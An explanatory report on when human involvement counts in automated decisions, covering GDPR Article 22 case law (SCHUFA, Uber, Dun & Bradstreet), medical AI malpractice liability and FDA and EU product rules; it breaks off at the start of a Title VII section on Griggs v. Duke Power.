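Suppose two banks use the same credit score. The first lets software refuse loans by itself, so it needs an exception, must tell applicants about the automation and its logic, and must offer a human review to anyone who asks. The second has an officer click "confirm" on each refusal. If that click counts as human involvement, the second bank has none of these duties, although the rest of the GDPR still applies.

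Applicants to the second bank may therefore be worse off. Article 22 gives them no right to ask for another person to review the case, and Lazcoz and de Hert point out that they also have no right to learn about the first reviewer or to contact that person.

People may also lose the right to an explanation when a human is involved in the decision. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("explain it to me one more time"; Metikoš, 2023) describes how the Amsterdam Court of Appeal limited the GDPR's right to information about an algorithm's logic to solely automated decisions. In 2020, the Austrian data protection authority had granted a request for this information even though the decision was not solely automated. Metikoš prefers the Austrian reading because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally takes. The AI Act's right to an explanation will partly fill this gap,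 but only for high-risk systems.

Europe's data protection authorities tried to remove the incentive to fabricate human involvement. Their joint guidelines, which they finalised in 2018, say that an organisation can't avoid Article 22 this way. If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. For human involvement to count, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

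This is a sensible standard, but an outsider can't easily check whether an organisation meets it. A bank can give its officer full authority in his job description but assign him 400 files a day, which leaves him little time to review each one. The standard in the guidelines also depends on knowing where the decision takes place, which was unclear in SCHUFA.

### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

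SCHUFA is a German company that sells credit scores. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified in the case as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but refused to reveal which facts it used and how it weighted them, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

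The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA. OQ challenged that decision before a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision.

In December 2023 the CJEU ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges reasoned that "decision" is a broad term that can include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculated its scores automatically. The effect on OQ was significant because, as the Wiesbaden court had found, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

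The judges also worried about a gap in the law. If the bank alone counted as making a decision, SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation. The bank might owe her one but couldn't give it, because it generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score.

The ruling made it much harder to avoid Article 22 by adding a person to the process. The CJEU did not need to examine what the bank's employees had done with OQ's application, because the relevant decision came before they saw it. A loan officer's involvement can take SCHUFA's score outside Article 22 only if it makes the bank rely less on the score. The same reasoning could apply to a company that sends employers a risk rating for each job applicant.

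The ruling permits credit scoring of this kind only under one of the three exceptions, and it left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law provided one. That court had serious doubts, since the German statute regulated the use of scores but not their production. The CJEU also didn't define "strongly". Refusal in almost all cases is enough, but it is unclear whether refusal in 70% of cases would be.

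Public bodies had reason to worry too. In April 2024 the Dutch government asked its data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, about the software it used to select tax returns and benefit applications. The authority responded with *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024).

### Uber and Ola: what the reviewers really did

Eight months before SCHUFA, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal looked closely at human reviewers in three linked judgments on the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. The drivers, most of whom worked in Britain, sued in the Netherlands with support from a drivers' union and the campaign group Worker Info Exchange.

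The most important of the three cases concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, an account by the law firm BDK Advokati, software first flagged possible fraud by applying dozens of rules. Two members of Uber's risk team then made the final decision, and Uber's protocols required them to analyse other facts and circumstances as well as the software's findings.

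On paper, Uber's process looks like good human review, and the Amsterdam District Court accepted it as such in 2021. According to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, the court relied on Uber's explanation that a specialised team investigated each signal and that two employees had to agree before Uber closed an account.

The appeal court wanted evidence of what the team had done in these particular cases, and found very little. Uber had not shown how the employees influenced the outcome or made clear "what the qualifications and level of knowledge of the employees" were, as quoted in TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*. The reviewers worked in Kraków, and there was no evidence that they had contacted three of the four drivers. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court also had no examples or figures for cases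 in which the team had talked to a suspended driver before deciding whether to close the account. It concluded that the review was not "much more than a purely symbolic act".

Uber had therefore broken Article 22 in three of the four cases. The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, and the court found this enough to make real human involvement plausible. That inference is a little generous to Uber, since the interviewer may never have intended to depart from the software's conclusion.

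The second Uber case concerned the systems that match drivers with passengers, set prices and calculate ratings. The court treated Uber's pricing as significant because, although a single fare is a small matter, the series of pricing decisions determines a driver's income. TaxiPoint reports that the court ordered Uber to explain how it used drivers' data to set prices and allocate rides.

In the Ola case, three drivers wanted to know how the company used their earnings profiles and "fraud probability scores", and Ola had to disclose this too. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) lists the fraud scores among the processes that the court counted as automated decisions, so the Amsterdam judges treated a score as a decision before the CJEU did.

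Both companies argued that explanations would expose trade secrets and help fraudsters. The court accepted that secrecy can justify withholding some details but found it disproportionate to withhold everything. Metikoš reports that the companies had to disclose the factors in a decision and their relative weight, in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons for it.

Uber said it was disappointed that the court had not recognised its "robust processes", including "meaningful human review". It added that the rulings concerned only a few British drivers whose accounts it had closed between 2018 and 2020. Uber was also slow to comply, and in October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each additional day of delay, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

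The dispute grew in 2026, when the foundation WIE International brought a collective claim in the Netherlands alleging that Uber breaks Article 22 by using software to set drivers' pay and allocate rides.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: an explanation people can use

People can do little to contest a decision if they don't know the reasons for it. In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet when it refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month.

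Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". The information she received also suggested that her credit was very good, although the assessment had found her unable to afford €10 a month. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company owed her a proper explanation or at least better reasons for refusing one, but she received nothing more. A court in Vienna then asked the CJEU what a proper explanation had to contain.

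The CJEU held in February 2025 that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough.

The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), mentions one useful form of explanation, telling the person how far different data would have changed the result. For example, CK might have learned that the company would have accepted her if she had lived at her address for two more years. She could then have checked whether the company had the right date for when she moved in.

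If a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or someone else's personal data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. A national law can't automatically exclude the right to an explanation whenever a trade secret is at stake.

The ruling affects what one can reasonably expect of human reviewers, though it does not concern them directly. A loan officer who couldn't give even this short explanation of a score would struggle to judge whether the score is wrong.

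### A test of meaningful involvement

No court has set out a complete test. The guidelines and judgments together suggest the questions below, though the question about explaining the score is an inference from Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

| Question | Basis |
|---|---|
| Did a person consider the case before the decision took effect? | Article 22 |
| Could that person change the result in practice? | Guidelines |
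| Did they understand the subject and the system? | Guidelines, Uber |
| Did they examine relevant evidence besides the score? | Guidelines, Uber |
| Did they hear from the person affected? | Uber |
| How often does a bad score lead to a bad outcome? | SCHUFA |
| Could they explain in plain words what produced the score? | Dun & Bradstreet Austria |
| Can the organisation prove this for the individual case? | Uber |

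Some of these questions matter more than others. A review doesn't count as human involvement if the reviewer has no power to change the result, whatever else she does. Failing to interview the applicant is less serious, since a careful reviewer can sometimes settle a case from the documents. Interviews mattered so much in the Uber case partly because Uber had little other evidence of human involvement.

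A loan officer who confirms 98% of the scores he sees may still be helping applicants with bad scores, or he may be doing nothing for them. For example, he might handle 1,000 applications a month, of which the software marks 200 "decline", and depart from the software 20 times. If he approved 20 of the applicants marked "decline", he helped one in ten of them. If he instead refused 20 applicants whom the software would have approved, all 200 applicants marked "decline" were still refused, and his review helped none of the people whom Article 22 is mainly meant to protect.

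The bank should therefore count how often he overrides refusals in particular, and also look at what he does with each file. One officer might check that the name and income match the application and then click "confirm". He has verified the software's inputs but has not considered whether to grant the loan, so the refusals are probably solely automated. Another might read the bank statements, phone applicants who fall just below the cut-off, and record why he agreed or disagreed with the score. If the bank lets him approve loans against the software's advice, his involvement is probably meaningful even at 98%, because a good score will usually be right.

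It also matters who produced the score. If it came from an agency like SCHUFA, the second officer's careful work might not exempt the agency from Article 22. He may still refuse 90% of applicants with bad scores, and a court could find that his decisions draw strongly on those scores. If the bank calculated the score itself, the same company produces the score and makes the decision, so the argument is more likely to be about what the officer did.

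A bank that fails the test has not necessarily broken the law. It can still try to rely on one of the exceptions, tell applicants that it automates the decision, and offer human review on request. That may be more honest than having an employee approve each decision without considering it. But the person who reviews a refusal must then have the power and information to reverse it, or this later review will be meaningless too.

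### What regulators have added

Regulators have tried to make the standard more practical. In *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) recommends that organisations examine a reviewer's authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence. Capacity, diligence and independence are useful additions because a reviewer with full formal authority can still lack the time or will to use it. Levitina also proposes that organisations set criteria for reviewers' moral character, which sounds difficult to audit.

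The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has done some of the most detailed work on human intervention. Its *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) equates "solely" automated with having no meaningful human intervention. The document's four chapters cover human factors, technology and design, process, and governance, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on tools for meaningful human intervention* (2025). This structure implies that an organisation's software or procedures can cause a bad review even when the reviewer is conscientious. After hearing from public bodies, companies and researchers, the authority announced its finished guidance in July 2025 in *Betere besluitvorming met AI* (2025) ("better decision-making with AI"). The European Data Protection Supervisor published its *Checklist on human intervention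 on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) in May 2026.

### Britain's new rule and the Commission's redraft

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. TaxiPoint reported that James Farrar of Worker Info Exchange called the Amsterdam rulings a "bittersweet victory" in 2023 because the British government was already planning to remove the protections the drivers had used. The bill containing that plan lapsed, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made much the same change, and the new rule took effect in February 2026.

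The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". When organisations judge whether involvement was meaningful, they must consider how far they relied on profiling, and ministers can make regulations on what counts. These provisions are close to the European guidelines. In a larger change, organisations may now generally make such decisions without relying on one of the old exceptions, unless they use sensitive data. They must still inform the person, let them comment on and contest the decision, and provide human intervention on request.

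A British driver could still argue that Uber's reviewers were a formality. If he won under the new rule, he would be entitled to these safeguards, but he could no longer argue that Uber needed an exception before it automated the decision. The change also gives companies less reason to add a token reviewer, since they gain less by pretending that a decision isn't automated.

The European Commission proposed a smaller change in November 2025, as part of the package that also led to the delay of the AI Act's high-risk rules. Its redraft would turn Article 22 from a right with exceptions into a list of the circumstances in which solely automated decisions are allowed. The list would contain the same three grounds, but a company could rely on the contract ground even if a human could have made the decision. At present, the guidelines interpret "necessary" strictly, so a bank with enough loan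 officers may struggle to show that it needs to automate its refusals. The redraft would remove that problem, and the bank might then have little reason to keep an officer who only clicks "confirm". The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must both agree before the redraft can become law.

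## Whether a clinician's final say reduces liability or creates it

A bank may avoid some duties under data protection law by adding a loan officer to its decisions, but a hospital can't remove malpractice liability as easily by giving a clinician the final say over an AI system. The clinician becomes an obvious person for an injured patient to sue, and the software's maker may gain a defence. The AI's advice can help or hurt the clinician in court, depending largely on whether she followed it.

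### What an injured patient has to prove

American negligence law requires the patient to prove that duty, breach, causation and damage are each more likely than not. Suppose software marks a spot on a chest scan, the radiologist dismisses it as an old scar, and it turns out to be cancer.

The radiologist owed the patient a duty of care, with or without the software. The two sides will mostly argue about breach, meaning whether her reading fell below the standard of care. Each will call an expert to say what a competent radiologist would have made of the spot the software marked. The mark is evidence against her, but it doesn't prove breach, because the software probably marks plenty of harmless scars too.

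The patient must also prove causation. If the cancer had already spread too far to treat, the radiologist's mistake made no difference to the outcome. Causation is often hard to prove in medicine, where even good treatment fails some patients, and it may be harder when nobody can reconstruct how a model reached its advice.

The last element, damage, limits how well malpractice law can enforce human review. A radiologist who approves 50 AI readings without looking at the scans is careless each time, but if all 50 readings were right, no patient has a claim against her.

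### Why the safest use of AI is to confirm usual practice

Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, analyzed how American malpractice law would probably treat a physician advised by an AI. In their example, a physician must choose a dose of chemotherapy for a woman with ovarian cancer. The AI recommends either the standard dose or a much higher one, its recommendation is right or wrong for this patient, and the physician follows or rejects it, which gives eight possible cases.

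| AI recommends | The advice is | Physician | Patient | Physician probably liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Right | Follows it | Does well | No |
| Standard dose | Right | Rejects it | Suffers harm | Yes |
| Standard dose | Wrong | Follows it | Suffers harm | No |
| Standard dose | Wrong | Rejects it | Does well | No |
| High dose | Right | Follows it | Does well | No |
| High dose | Right | Rejects it | Suffers harm | No |
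| High dose | Wrong | Follows it | Suffers harm | Yes |
| High dose | Wrong | Rejects it | Does well | No |

The physician is never liable when she gives the standard dose, even if the patient does badly. She is liable in only two cases, and in both she gave the high dose and it harmed the patient. The AI's recommendation does not affect her liability.

This creates a bad incentive. Suppose the AI recommends the high dose for 100 patients and is right about 90 of them. A physician who always follows it harms ten patients and may face ten claims. A physician who gives all 100 the standard dose harms the 90 who needed the high dose, but none of them has a good claim.

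Price and colleagues therefore concluded that the safest way to use medical AI is "as a confirmatory tool to support existing decision-making processes" (quoted in AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*). They saw this as a problem, because an AI that is better than physicians will sometimes disagree with them, and it could do the most good in those cases. An AI that only confirms usual practice may still save time or remind a tired physician of a guideline.

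The eight cases are deliberately simple. Real physicians rarely choose between a clearly standard treatment and a clearly non-standard one, and experts often disagree about what the standard is.

### If using AI becomes standard care

The standard of care depends largely on what competent clinicians do, so it changes as their practice does. If most oncologists came to rely on dosing software, two results in the table could reverse. A physician who followed incorrect advice to give the high dose could argue in her defense that her colleagues would have done the same. Rejecting correct advice to give the high dose could make a physician liable.

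HealthExec reports that Price and colleagues expected the defence to emerge well before the new liability. One reason is that American courts generally accept a practice that a "respectable minority" of physicians follows, even if most others have abandoned it. A physician who keeps to the old dose could rely on that rule for years. The rule may not protect an early adopter of the software until enough colleagues have adopted it too.

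FDA clearance, professional guidelines and expert testimony will all count as evidence that this change has happened, but no single event will settle when it did. The timing will probably differ between specialties. Using AI to read scans could become standard long before using it to choose drugs.

The law professors Michael Froomkin and Ian Kerr and the computer scientist Joelle Pineau warned in 2019 that if physicians risk a lawsuit whenever they reject an AI's advice, they may stop exercising their own judgment and eventually lose the skill to do so. Nobody would then notice if the AI got worse, for instance because the patient population had changed since its training. The respectable minority rule makes this less likely in the near future because it protects physicians who continue to practice without AI.

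Even if using AI became standard, following it blindly probably would not. A competent physician would still question a dose that a misplaced decimal point had made ten times too high. It is less clear what she should do about an unusual but plausible recommendation whose basis she cannot inspect. A court might expect her to know at least whether anyone had tested the software on patients like hers.

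Clinicians may also have to consider AI advice they never requested. *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (Etkin and Joralemon, 2026) argues that malpractice law may come to require physicians to ask patients whether a chatbot has advised them about their medicines. A patient who has stopped taking a drug on a chatbot's advice might not mention it unless asked.

### Mock jurors mostly favour the AI's advice

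Price and colleagues analysed legal doctrine, but American juries often decide whether a physician acted reasonably. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested how potential jurors would judge the same kind of case. In March 2020, the researchers recruited a nationally representative sample of about 2,000 American adults and analysed the answers of 1,356. Most of those excluded had failed comprehension checks.

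Each participant read one of four versions of the ovarian cancer story. The AI recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg every three weeks or a non-standard dose of 4,500 mg, and the physician accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, with higher ratings implying less risk of liability.

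Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 with 1,202 American and 1,358 German adults. They also surveyed 248 German physicians, because German courts usually rely on a medical expert they appoint. The table compares the average ratings with the result Price and colleagues predicted from existing law.

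| What the physician did | Predicted result | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted advice to give the standard dose | Not liable | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Accepted advice to give the high dose | Liable | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | About 6.1 |
| Rejected advice to give the high dose | Not liable | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Rejected advice to give the standard dose | Liable | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

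Jurors' ratings fit the doctrine when a physician accepts advice to give the standard dose: every group gave that physician the highest or nearly the highest rating. Their ratings depart from the doctrine when the advice is to give the high dose. Under the doctrinal analysis, the physician should be liable if she accepts that advice and the patient suffers, but not if she rejects it. Yet the Americans surveyed in 2020 rated acceptance slightly more reasonable than rejection, and the three later groups saw no meaningful difference.

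Tobia and colleagues conclude that jurors consider both whether the care was standard and whether the physician followed the AI. When the AI recommended the high dose, participants' ratings formed a single cluster. They would have formed two if some participants had trusted only the AI and others only usual practice.

The later American results show a similar but weaker pattern. In 2020, accepting advice to give the standard dose scored 1.9 points higher than rejecting it, and in 2023 the gap was 0.7. The two studies worded the question a little differently, so the smaller gap doesn't prove that Americans became less impressed by AI.

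Part of the penalty for rejecting advice may also come from hindsight. The patient was harmed in every scenario, so the physician had always either accepted wrong advice or rejected correct advice. Participants may have disliked her ignoring advice that proved correct, and might be kinder to a physician who rejected bad advice but made a different mistake.

### A radiologist who misses what the AI found

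Hindsight is even harder to avoid in radiology, where the scan and the software's mark both remain on file. In a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to judge radiologists who had missed something important. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes two cases, one in which the radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain and another in which the radiologist missed an abnormality in the chest and the patient died after a delay in treatment.

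Each participant got one of five versions at random, which differed in what they said about AI. In the brain case, just over 56% sided with the patient when the story didn't mention AI, and 50% did when an AI had also missed the bleeding. When the AI had found the bleeding and the radiologist had not, nearly three-quarters sided with the patient.

Bernstein calls this an "AI penalty". An AI that caught the bleeding raised the share siding with the patient by almost 20 percentage points compared with no AI, while one that also missed it lowered the share by only about 6. The software will presumably help radiologists notice some bleeds they would have missed, and those patients won't sue. A radiologist using AI could therefore face fewer claims but find each one harder to defend.

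Jurors became more forgiving when they learned that AI makes mistakes. Only a third of participants sided with the patient when they were told that the AI had also missed the bleeding and were given its false omission rate, the share of scans marked clear that do contain a bleed. Bernstein suspects that people otherwise treat AI as "magic". So a radiologist's lawyer has good reason to introduce the software's error rates, if the hospital or the maker has measured them.

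The order in which the radiologist works also matters. In March 2026, researchers from Brown, Penn State and Seton Hall published a follow-up in *Nature Health* that tested a change in workflow, according to Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. The preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, describes a 50-year-old who went to an emergency department with signs of a stroke. The AI correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient then received a blood thinner and suffered irreversible brain damage.

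Of the 282 participants, 142 read that the radiologist had examined the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. The other 140 read that she had examined it twice, first without the AI and then with it, and had reached the same conclusion both times. In the single-read group, 106 people (74.7%) thought she had failed in her duty, compared with 74 (52.9%) in the double-read group.

Double reading therefore removed most or all of the AI penalty. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) points out that the share siding with the patient was close to that in the earlier study's version without AI. The experiment did not establish why. One possibility is that a first reading without the AI shows that the radiologist formed her own opinion instead of casually dismissing the AI's.

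A radiology department should be cautious about adopting double reading on this evidence. The experiment measured how blameworthy the radiologist seemed, not whether she would miss fewer bleeds, and it tested only a case in which the AI was right. A second reading also takes time that she could spend on another patient.

### From a mock jury to a courtroom

These experiments leave out much of a real lawsuit. Participants read a short scenario and answered alone, while jurors hear opposing experts, receive instructions from a judge and deliberate together before they reach a verdict.

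Most malpractice cases also settle or otherwise end before reaching a jury. If a physician rejected advice to give the high dose and indisputably gave standard care, a judge could rule in her favour without a trial. Jurors' doubts about her would then matter little, though they might matter more in a settlement, since each side bargains partly on how it expects a jury to decide.

The studies also assume that the patient was harmed, whereas a physician deciding whether to follow the AI has to consider how likely harm is. Her risk of liability is the chance of harm multiplied by the chance of being found liable if harm occurs. If she thinks that following the AI carries a 4% chance of injuring the patient, and that a jury would then find her liable half the time, her risk is 2%. If rejecting the AI cuts the chance of injury to 2% but raises the chance of being found liable for an injury to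 75%, her risk falls to 1.5%.

Stremitzer made much the same point in *Irène Buvat and Ken Herrmann Talk with Alexander Stremitzer, Kevin Tobia*, an interview about the 2020 experiment. Herrmann, a physician, had concluded from the results that he should follow the AI. Stremitzer replied that a doctor with strong reason to think the AI wrong should still reject its advice, because there is no liability without harm. He also thought it would be hugely valuable for doctors to record their disagreements with the AI. Tobia added that nobody had yet tested whether a recorded explanation changes how jurors judge the doctor.

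Tacconelli and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that there were still too few real negligence cases involving medical AI to study. Until courts rule on some, lawyers have to reason from older malpractice law and from experiments like these.

### Hospitals

A patient can often sue the hospital as well as the clinician. If the clinician is an employee, the hospital is generally liable for negligence in her work. Many American hospital physicians are independent contractors, but the hospital may still be liable if it presented them as its own staff and the patient reasonably relied on that.

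A hospital can also be liable for its own negligence. American law requires hospitals to check physicians' competence before letting them practise and at intervals afterwards. A patient could argue that a hospital should vet an AI system similarly, by asking how its makers tested it, what errors it has made and whether it works on local patients. No court had accepted this argument in a reported decision by 2024, and some judges may think buying software is too different from hiring a doctor.

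A New Mexico case about jaw implants, *Parker v. St. Vincent Hospital*, shows why courts may hesitate to hold hospitals liable for the products they use. The appeals court refused to make the hospital strictly liable for a badly designed implant that the physician had chosen. It left open whether hospitals must investigate the products they use, because investigation might cost a lot and repeat the FDA's work. The concern about repeating the FDA's work is weaker for AI that the FDA has never reviewed, but many hospitals lack the expertise to test such software.

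In *Locating Liability for Medical AI*, Price and Cohen (2023) propose making hospitals broadly liable for negligent injuries within their systems. They argue that medical AI can perform very differently from one place to another, so someone has to adapt and monitor it locally. A hospital can do that far better than an individual physician, who sees only her own patients. Liability would shift to the developer if it withheld information the hospital needs.

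This proposal would put more pressure on the organisation that chooses the software and sets the clinician's workload. It might not protect her from a lawsuit, but it would make it harder for a hospital to blame her for the system's failures when she had little control over them.

### Why developers can stand behind the clinician

A patient who sues a software developer can claim negligence or rely on product liability law, which can make a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer took every care. Suppose a company trained a cancer-dosing model mostly on white patients, and the model recommends a harmful dose for a Black patient. The patient could argue that the design was defective, or that the company should have warned physicians about the gap in the training data.

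Most American courts have so far hesitated to apply product liability to healthcare software. They have tended to see it as a service that helps a physician who makes the decision, rather than a product that causes harm by itself. So the clinician's final say supports the developer's defence, even if she rarely disagrees with the software.

A second defence comes from drug law. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a manufacturer that gives a physician adequate warnings about a drug doesn't also have to warn the patient, because the physician knows the patient and can pass on what matters. Etkin and Joralemon think the doctrine may protect AI developers in the same way when their software's output goes to a clinician rather than directly to the patient.

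The doctrine covers only claims that the maker failed to warn, so it doesn't excuse a defective design. The maker also still has to give the physician adequate warnings. Some scholars doubt that a physician can act as an intermediary for a system whose reasoning she cannot see, because she cannot explain its risks to a patient, as she would a drug's known side effects, if nobody has shown them to her.

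This defence does not apply where software advises patients directly, because there is no clinician to warn. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal court held in May 2025 that a chatbot could count as a product in a design-defect claim. The parties settled in January 2026, before any appeal. The case suggests that at least some courts will apply product liability to AI, though it was not about medical advice.

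Contracts can determine who finally pays long before a patient sues, since a hospital may agree to cover the vendor's losses or the vendor may agree to cover the hospital's. Medical Economics (2025) quotes the law professor Sara Gerke as saying that physicians and hospitals currently bear the burden of liability. Her team held focus groups with 18 American and European surgeons, who generally accepted that final responsibility remained theirs when they used AI. The sample is too small to represent the profession, but the surgeons' view fits how courts have approached software.

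The clinician is also easier for a patient's lawyer to sue than the developer. Malpractice law has long-established rules for judging her conduct, and her name is in the patient's record. To sue the developer, the lawyer may have to persuade a court that software is a product and then prove what was wrong with a model that the developer keeps secret.

### The FDA exemption for software that a clinician can check

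The 21st Century Cures Act's exemption from device regulation gives developers another reason to keep a clinician in the loop. The current official interpretation is in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance from January 2026. The FDA issued one version on 6 January and replaced it on 29 January. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the later version, lists four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

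- it does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as heart traces;
- it displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines;
- it supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment;
- it enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on it.

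A program that turns a radiologist's own findings into a draft summary with a recommended diagnosis may avoid the FDA's device requirements. If it also analyses the image to produce those findings, it fails the first condition and is a device.

The guidance is more lenient about software that makes only one recommendation. Normally, a specific output or directive fails the third condition because it does more than support the clinician's judgment. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules. For example, it might not enforce them against a program that recommends a particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms and history. It would still regulate a program that predicts whether a patient will have a heart attack in the next 24 hours.

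Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the 6 January version of the guidance kept many existing policies and was not a fundamental deregulatory shift. The guidance is not binding.

The fourth condition concerns what the developer intends the software to let a clinician do, so a tool could presumably remain exempt even if busy doctors seldom check its reasoning. If a doctor follows bad advice, the patient's lawyer can point out that the software showed her the basis for it and that she was free to reject it. Letting doctors review the software's reasoning can therefore spare the developer regulation while making a doctor's mistake look worse.

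FDA review does not usually protect a developer from lawsuits either. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed state-law claims about the safety of a device that had passed one of the FDA's lighter reviews, which mainly checks whether a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it held that premarket approval, the FDA's strictest review, blocks most such claims. Almost all AI devices have gone through the lighter review, and only three had received premarket approval by 2024. Having a clinician make the final decision therefore probably protects the typical developer better than FDA clearance does.

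### Tools that decide without a clinician

Developers of autonomous tools cannot use a clinician's final say as a defense against liability. Digital Diagnostics, which makes the IDx-DR test for diabetic eye disease, carries malpractice insurance and accepts liability for injuries the system causes.

The maker's promise to accept liability for the tool's errors makes commercial sense. A family doctor who cannot read retinal photographs would be foolish to buy the tool if she had to answer for its mistakes. The promise is also some evidence of the tool's quality, because keeping it would be expensive for a company that expected many errors. An insurer has its own reason to examine the system before covering it.

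The promise is easier to make for a narrow task. IDx-DR checks for one disease in one kind of image, so its maker can measure how often it fails and estimate the cost. A system such as MAI-DxO, which is designed to diagnose almost anything, could go wrong in many more ways.

Under an agreement with the state of Utah, a company called Doctronic is piloting an AI that renews prescriptions autonomously. Etkin and Joralemon note that the pilot covers only drugs on a defined list and excludes controlled substances. They also say that it raises separate questions about professional licences and about companies practising medicine.

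A renewal carries less risk than a new prescription because a clinician has already chosen the drug. But the patient's condition may have changed since then. If the AI renews a drug that has become dangerous for her, her lawyer could blame the company for the renewal or the original prescriber for failing to monitor her. The prescriber will reasonably object that she never saw the renewal.

### Europe's new rules on defective software

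European patients will soon have a stronger claim against software makers. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law by that date. The 1985 directive continues to cover earlier products.

The new directive expressly treats software as a product, including AI that a hospital uses over the internet. It excludes free and open-source software unless someone supplies it commercially. An injured patient must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. The maker can also be liable for defects that arise after the sale from updates or other changes under its control.

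A patient could still find it very hard to prove a defect in an AI system, so the directive makes this easier in two ways. Once she has presented a plausible claim, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the maker refuses. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect, a causal link or both, the court must also presume them once the patient shows that they are likely. The maker can try to rebut these presumptions.

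Under one provision, a mistake by someone else that contributed to the harm does not reduce the maker's liability to the patient, even if that person is a clinician who had the final say. Suppose software wrongly marks a scan as clear and a radiologist carelessly agrees. If the software was defective, the patient can claim her full loss from its maker, which may then seek a contribution from the radiologist under national law.

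The maker can still argue that its software was not defective, since no diagnostic tool catches everything. Courts will consider what safety people are entitled to expect, taking the instructions into account. A maker that clearly told radiologists to examine every scan themselves may have a better defence than one that advertised its software as a replacement for a second reader. Courts will also have to decide whether that instruction was realistic when the maker could foresee that busy radiologists wouldn't follow it.

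Claims against clinicians still fall mostly under national negligence law. The European Commission proposed a second law in September 2022, the AI Liability Directive, to help people prove fault when AI caused them harm. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had led to the AI's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

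Patients whose clinicians make the final decision lost little from the proposal's withdrawal, because its preamble excluded harm that resulted from a human decision when the AI had only supplied information or advice. The Commission reasoned that such harm could be traced to a person in the ordinary way, so the patient needed no special help.

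## How a neutral hiring procedure becomes unlawful under Title VII

In the United States, a rejected job applicant can win a disparate-impact case under Title VII if a neutral hiring procedure rejects one race or sex much more often than another and the employer can't justify it. The applicant doesn't have to prove that anyone was prejudiced or careless, whereas a patient suing a clinician for negligence has to prove carelessness. Hiring software makes disparate-impact claims more likely because it applies the same procedure to thousands of people and usually leaves a record of who passed.

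### Griggs v. Duke Power

Until 1965, Duke Power's generating station in Draper, North Carolina, employed Black workers only in its labour department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in any other department. The company then dropped that restriction but required a high-school diploma from anyone who wanted to transfer out of the labour department. New recruits to the other departments also had to pass two aptitude tests.

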